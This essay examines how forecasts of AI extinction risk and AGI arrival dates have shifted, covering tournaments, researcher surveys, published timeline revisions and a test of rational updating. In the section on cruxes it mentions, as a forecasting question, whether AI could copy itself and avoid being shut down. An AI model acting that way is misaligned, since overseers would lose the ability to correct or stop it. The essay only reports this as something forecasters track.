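The organizers of the 2022 tournament rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade and to listen. But discussion changed few minds, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and experts gave it 3%. When the organizers called a few participants back in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their earlier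 answers. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus users raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the tournament spread participants' efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. The organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them. He wanted to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't get superforecasters who suspected that recent progress was hype to look closely at why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who saw a big mystery in how an AI could understand causality, and he referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The tournament is therefore weak evidence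 of how well the arguments persuade people who study them closely.

When Alexander saw the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which multiplied his odds by 0.5 to 0.7. He might have lowered it further, but McCluskey's account suggested that many participants had relied on arguments he already considered bad.

### Eight weeks on one question

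A later project gave fewer people more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who considered an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

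| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has at least one of several very bad effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

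The concerned group's odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, because each could summarize the other's case well.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would impress skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving even one of the top cruxes should close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Often-discussed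 questions about progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes.

These forecasts mostly concern risk, not dates. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, though they could still have disagreed about 2043. Their largest disagreement about timing was over when AI would become the main force in the world, where their estimates differed by 405 years. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, sees a similar pattern in the wider debate. She suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about AI now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

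One commenter on the study suggested that the concerned group had to use longer arguments because they were predicting a break with the past. A second commenter thought this was probably right, but replied that a complicated argument is not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people who strongly disagreed, some of whom had presumably already heard and rejected the other side's main arguments, so undecided people might have changed their estimates more.

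Much less is known about how Open Philanthropy's contest affected its judges' estimates. The judges gave most weight to considerations that changed their beliefs, so the winning essays presumably changed their minds about something. But the foundation appears to have published only the judges' pre-contest credences for AGI by 2043. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those credences rose, fell or moved closer together.

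### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

The large surveys of AI researchers show a sudden change after a long period of stability.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even the small first change suggests that respondents had seen some encouraging progress, because if they had thought HLMI had the same chance of arriving in every remaining year, six years without it would have pushed the date from 2061 to 2067.

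The answers about particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing a task moved only one year earlier on average. The dates for 11 tasks moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The forecast time to HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, while a one-year drop would be proportionally as large only for a task three years away. Respondents may have concluded that AI was becoming more general, or they may have found it easier to imagine HLMI after using a chatbot.

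Each of these surveys drew mainly on new people, so the average could change because different people answered. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by contacting the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They could match the answers of 49 who responded to the same version of the question both times. This group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. About three of those 14 years could reflect the time that had passed between the surveys, and the change wasn't statistically significant in a group this small.

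Researchers surveyed in 2019 also expected some individual achievements much sooner than those surveyed in 2016. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059. In both 2019 and 2023, forecasts for particular tasks and for human-level AI moved by very different amounts, but in 2019 the forecast for human-level AI didn't get earlier.

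The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can follow the same people more closely. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

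Nine months later, 74% of participants were within one level of their earlier answer, 15% had moved up by more than a level, and 11% had moved down by more than a level. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The answers look stable partly because the scale is coarse. Someone could move from credit cards to electricity and still be within one level. The question was about AI's impact, so the answers don't show how far participants revised their dates for AGI.

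### Forecasters who publish their changes

Samotsvety revised its forecast within months. In 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and in January 2023 it gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A straight line between the new figures gives about 52% by the end of 2042. Moving from 32% to 52% takes a Bayes factor of 2.3, though the group called its old figures only "a bit lower" than the new ones.

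Some of that change could come from the definition, because the new forecast used a demanding version of the Turing test instead of the earlier economic definition. The group explained the change by saying that its members had spent more time thinking, and that they relied less on general starting points such as Laplace's rule and more on imagining each year of AI progress. They had also used the latest systems and seen reports that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI.

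The forecast on Metaculus moved further. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that the median forecast for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026, forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before. If forecasters had assumed the same chance of AGI arriving in each future year, given that it hadn't arrived already, a year passing without AGI would have moved both dates back by one year, half of the delay. The group of forecasters also changes over time, so the change doesn't show how far any one person revised their forecast. The site's definition of AGI requires some robotic skills but no ability to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

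Ajeya Cotra has revised her dates several times. Her 2020 model, which Carlsmith relied on, put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Early in 2026 she again found her forecasts too cautious. A model released soon after her January forecast scored about 12 hours on METR's measure for 50% success, already half of what she had expected by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she warned against taking that score literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

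Two members of the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, have the longest published records. The table gives some of their median dates for AGI, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
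|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The first two dates for Kokotajlo are rough reconstructions from the probability he gave human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% and later 40%. He had made most of his revision by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, while Lifland didn't move his median to before 2043 until 2024.

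Lifland has been unusually candid about why he revised his forecast. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035, partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and he has forgotten the other reasons. He may have been responding sensibly to well-informed colleagues or just yielding to social pressure, and he may not know which.

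In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later for the first time, from 2027 to 2028. Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him with an analysis of the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. But even a forecaster who records every change can't always tell whether an argument or an event caused it. Kokotajlo suspected that the analysis convinced him only because events had already shaped his intuitions, including a slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

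Both men moved their forecasts later again during 2025. Lifland corrected errors in the project's forecasting model and saw evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) explains why progress could be disappointing even when it was faster than the historical trend. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that by August 2025 AI might have a 50% success rate on tasks that take people eight hours, as measured by METR. The length of tasks AI could complete at that rate was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically, but it was still well short of eight hours. Since progress hadn't been as fast as he had thought it might be, it made sense to expect AGI somewhat later.

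Some newspapers exaggerated these delays by comparing 2027, the year the project had called most likely, with later medians. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario *AI 2027* came out. The changes of 2025 matter little for a forecast of AGI by 2043, because every median in the last four rows of the table is before that year. Both men therefore gave AGI by 2043 a probability above 50% throughout, at least on their definition, which doesn't include physical work.

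The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. By April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still saw a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

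The August figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because the question changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasters hadn't previously agreed whether to allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. From August on, they all assumed no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who had been allowing for one would therefore have to give an earlier date, even without any news.

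Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared real progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of that pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% when more data came in. A forecaster can use such a ratio to push back the remaining dates in a scenario, though this assumes the ratio will stay roughly constant.

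### The METR report of November 2026

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

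Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

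They calculated that AI was making research at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Evidence this surprising is a reason both to expect fast progress and to doubt the model. For one new estimate, they kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a match with a smaller speed-up in May, the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

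In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to think that people had overreacted. One reason was that Anthropic could have been running more experiments because it had more computing power. In one model, doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its trend, makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubted employees' reports of how much AI helped them. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

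Tadepalli's other main objection is that the report covers only AI research, not other expert work. It gives no evidence about how hard it will be for AI to collect data in other fields, or about robots and factories. A forecaster whose definition of AGI includes physical work should therefore revise less than Lifland and colleagues did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people were revising their estimates in the right direction, but that many were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, so he thought people should have made much of the change months earlier. He also worried that some were now going too far, and put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

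Company leaders have also given early dates, though with different definitions. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer," according to The Free Press Journal. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. Legg's term means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That is a much lower standard than discovering general relativity, so the two forecasts don't conflict.

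80,000 Hours warns that company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, since they chose this work and have to raise money for it. But they know the most about unreleased systems, and their recent forecasts have been among the most accurate, even if too optimistic.

### Were the revisions rational?

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of such a run would have been 1 in 32. But a rational forecaster can expect many small moves in one direction and a rare large one in the other, so the run doesn't prove that Lifland made a mistake.

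The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a better test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It applies to the probability of one fixed claim, such as AGI by 2043. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Their measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

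The proof uses the rule that expected changes cancel out. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is tomorrow's, the average of p₁ is p₀, so

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = average of p₁² − p₀²

and

p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁) = average of p₁² − p₀².

The two right-hand sides are the same. This holds for every later revision too, so it also holds for the totals.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2043 goes from 20% to 32%, then to 50%, then to 65%. The movement is

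0.12² + 0.18² + 0.15² = 0.069.

The fall in uncertainty is

0.20 × 0.80 − 0.65 × 0.35 = −0.068,

which is negative because the forecaster is now less certain than at the start. Movement therefore exceeds the fall in uncertainty by about 0.14, when the average for a Bayesian should be zero.

This looks like overreaction, but a little algebra shows how the excess arises. A single revision contributes

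(p₁ − p₀) × (1 − 2p₀).

Any rise from below 50% therefore adds to the excess and any fall from below 50% reduces it, whatever the reason. The move from 50% to 65% adds nothing. The excess also depends on the size of each step. A forecaster who jumped straight from 20% to 65% would have an excess of 0.27, while one who made the same change in many tiny steps would have about 0.07.

A rational forecaster can follow such a path. Suppose her next piece of news will move her from 20% to either 65% or 0%. To be coherent, she must give the rise a 31% chance. Her excess is 0.27 if her probability rises and −0.12 if it falls. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero, but anyone who examined only the forecasters whose probabilities rose would wrongly conclude that they had all overreacted.

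Adding more forecasters doesn't help if they all respond to the same news. If a thousand people went from 20% to 65% after reading METR's report, their average excess would be 0.27, and a naive calculation would make that figure look extremely precise, even though it would be based on one observation repeated a thousand times. The 2023 survey has the same problem, since nearly everyone who answered it had seen the success of ChatGPT.

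The published records are also poorly suited to the test. Most give median dates, which move later as time passes even if nothing else happens, and others combine different people or change the definition of AGI. The test needs many unrelated questions on which the same people repeatedly give probabilities. If each question's excess varied as much as in the example with 65% and 0%, detecting an average excess of 0.05 would take about 50 questions, of which AGI by 2043 would be only one.
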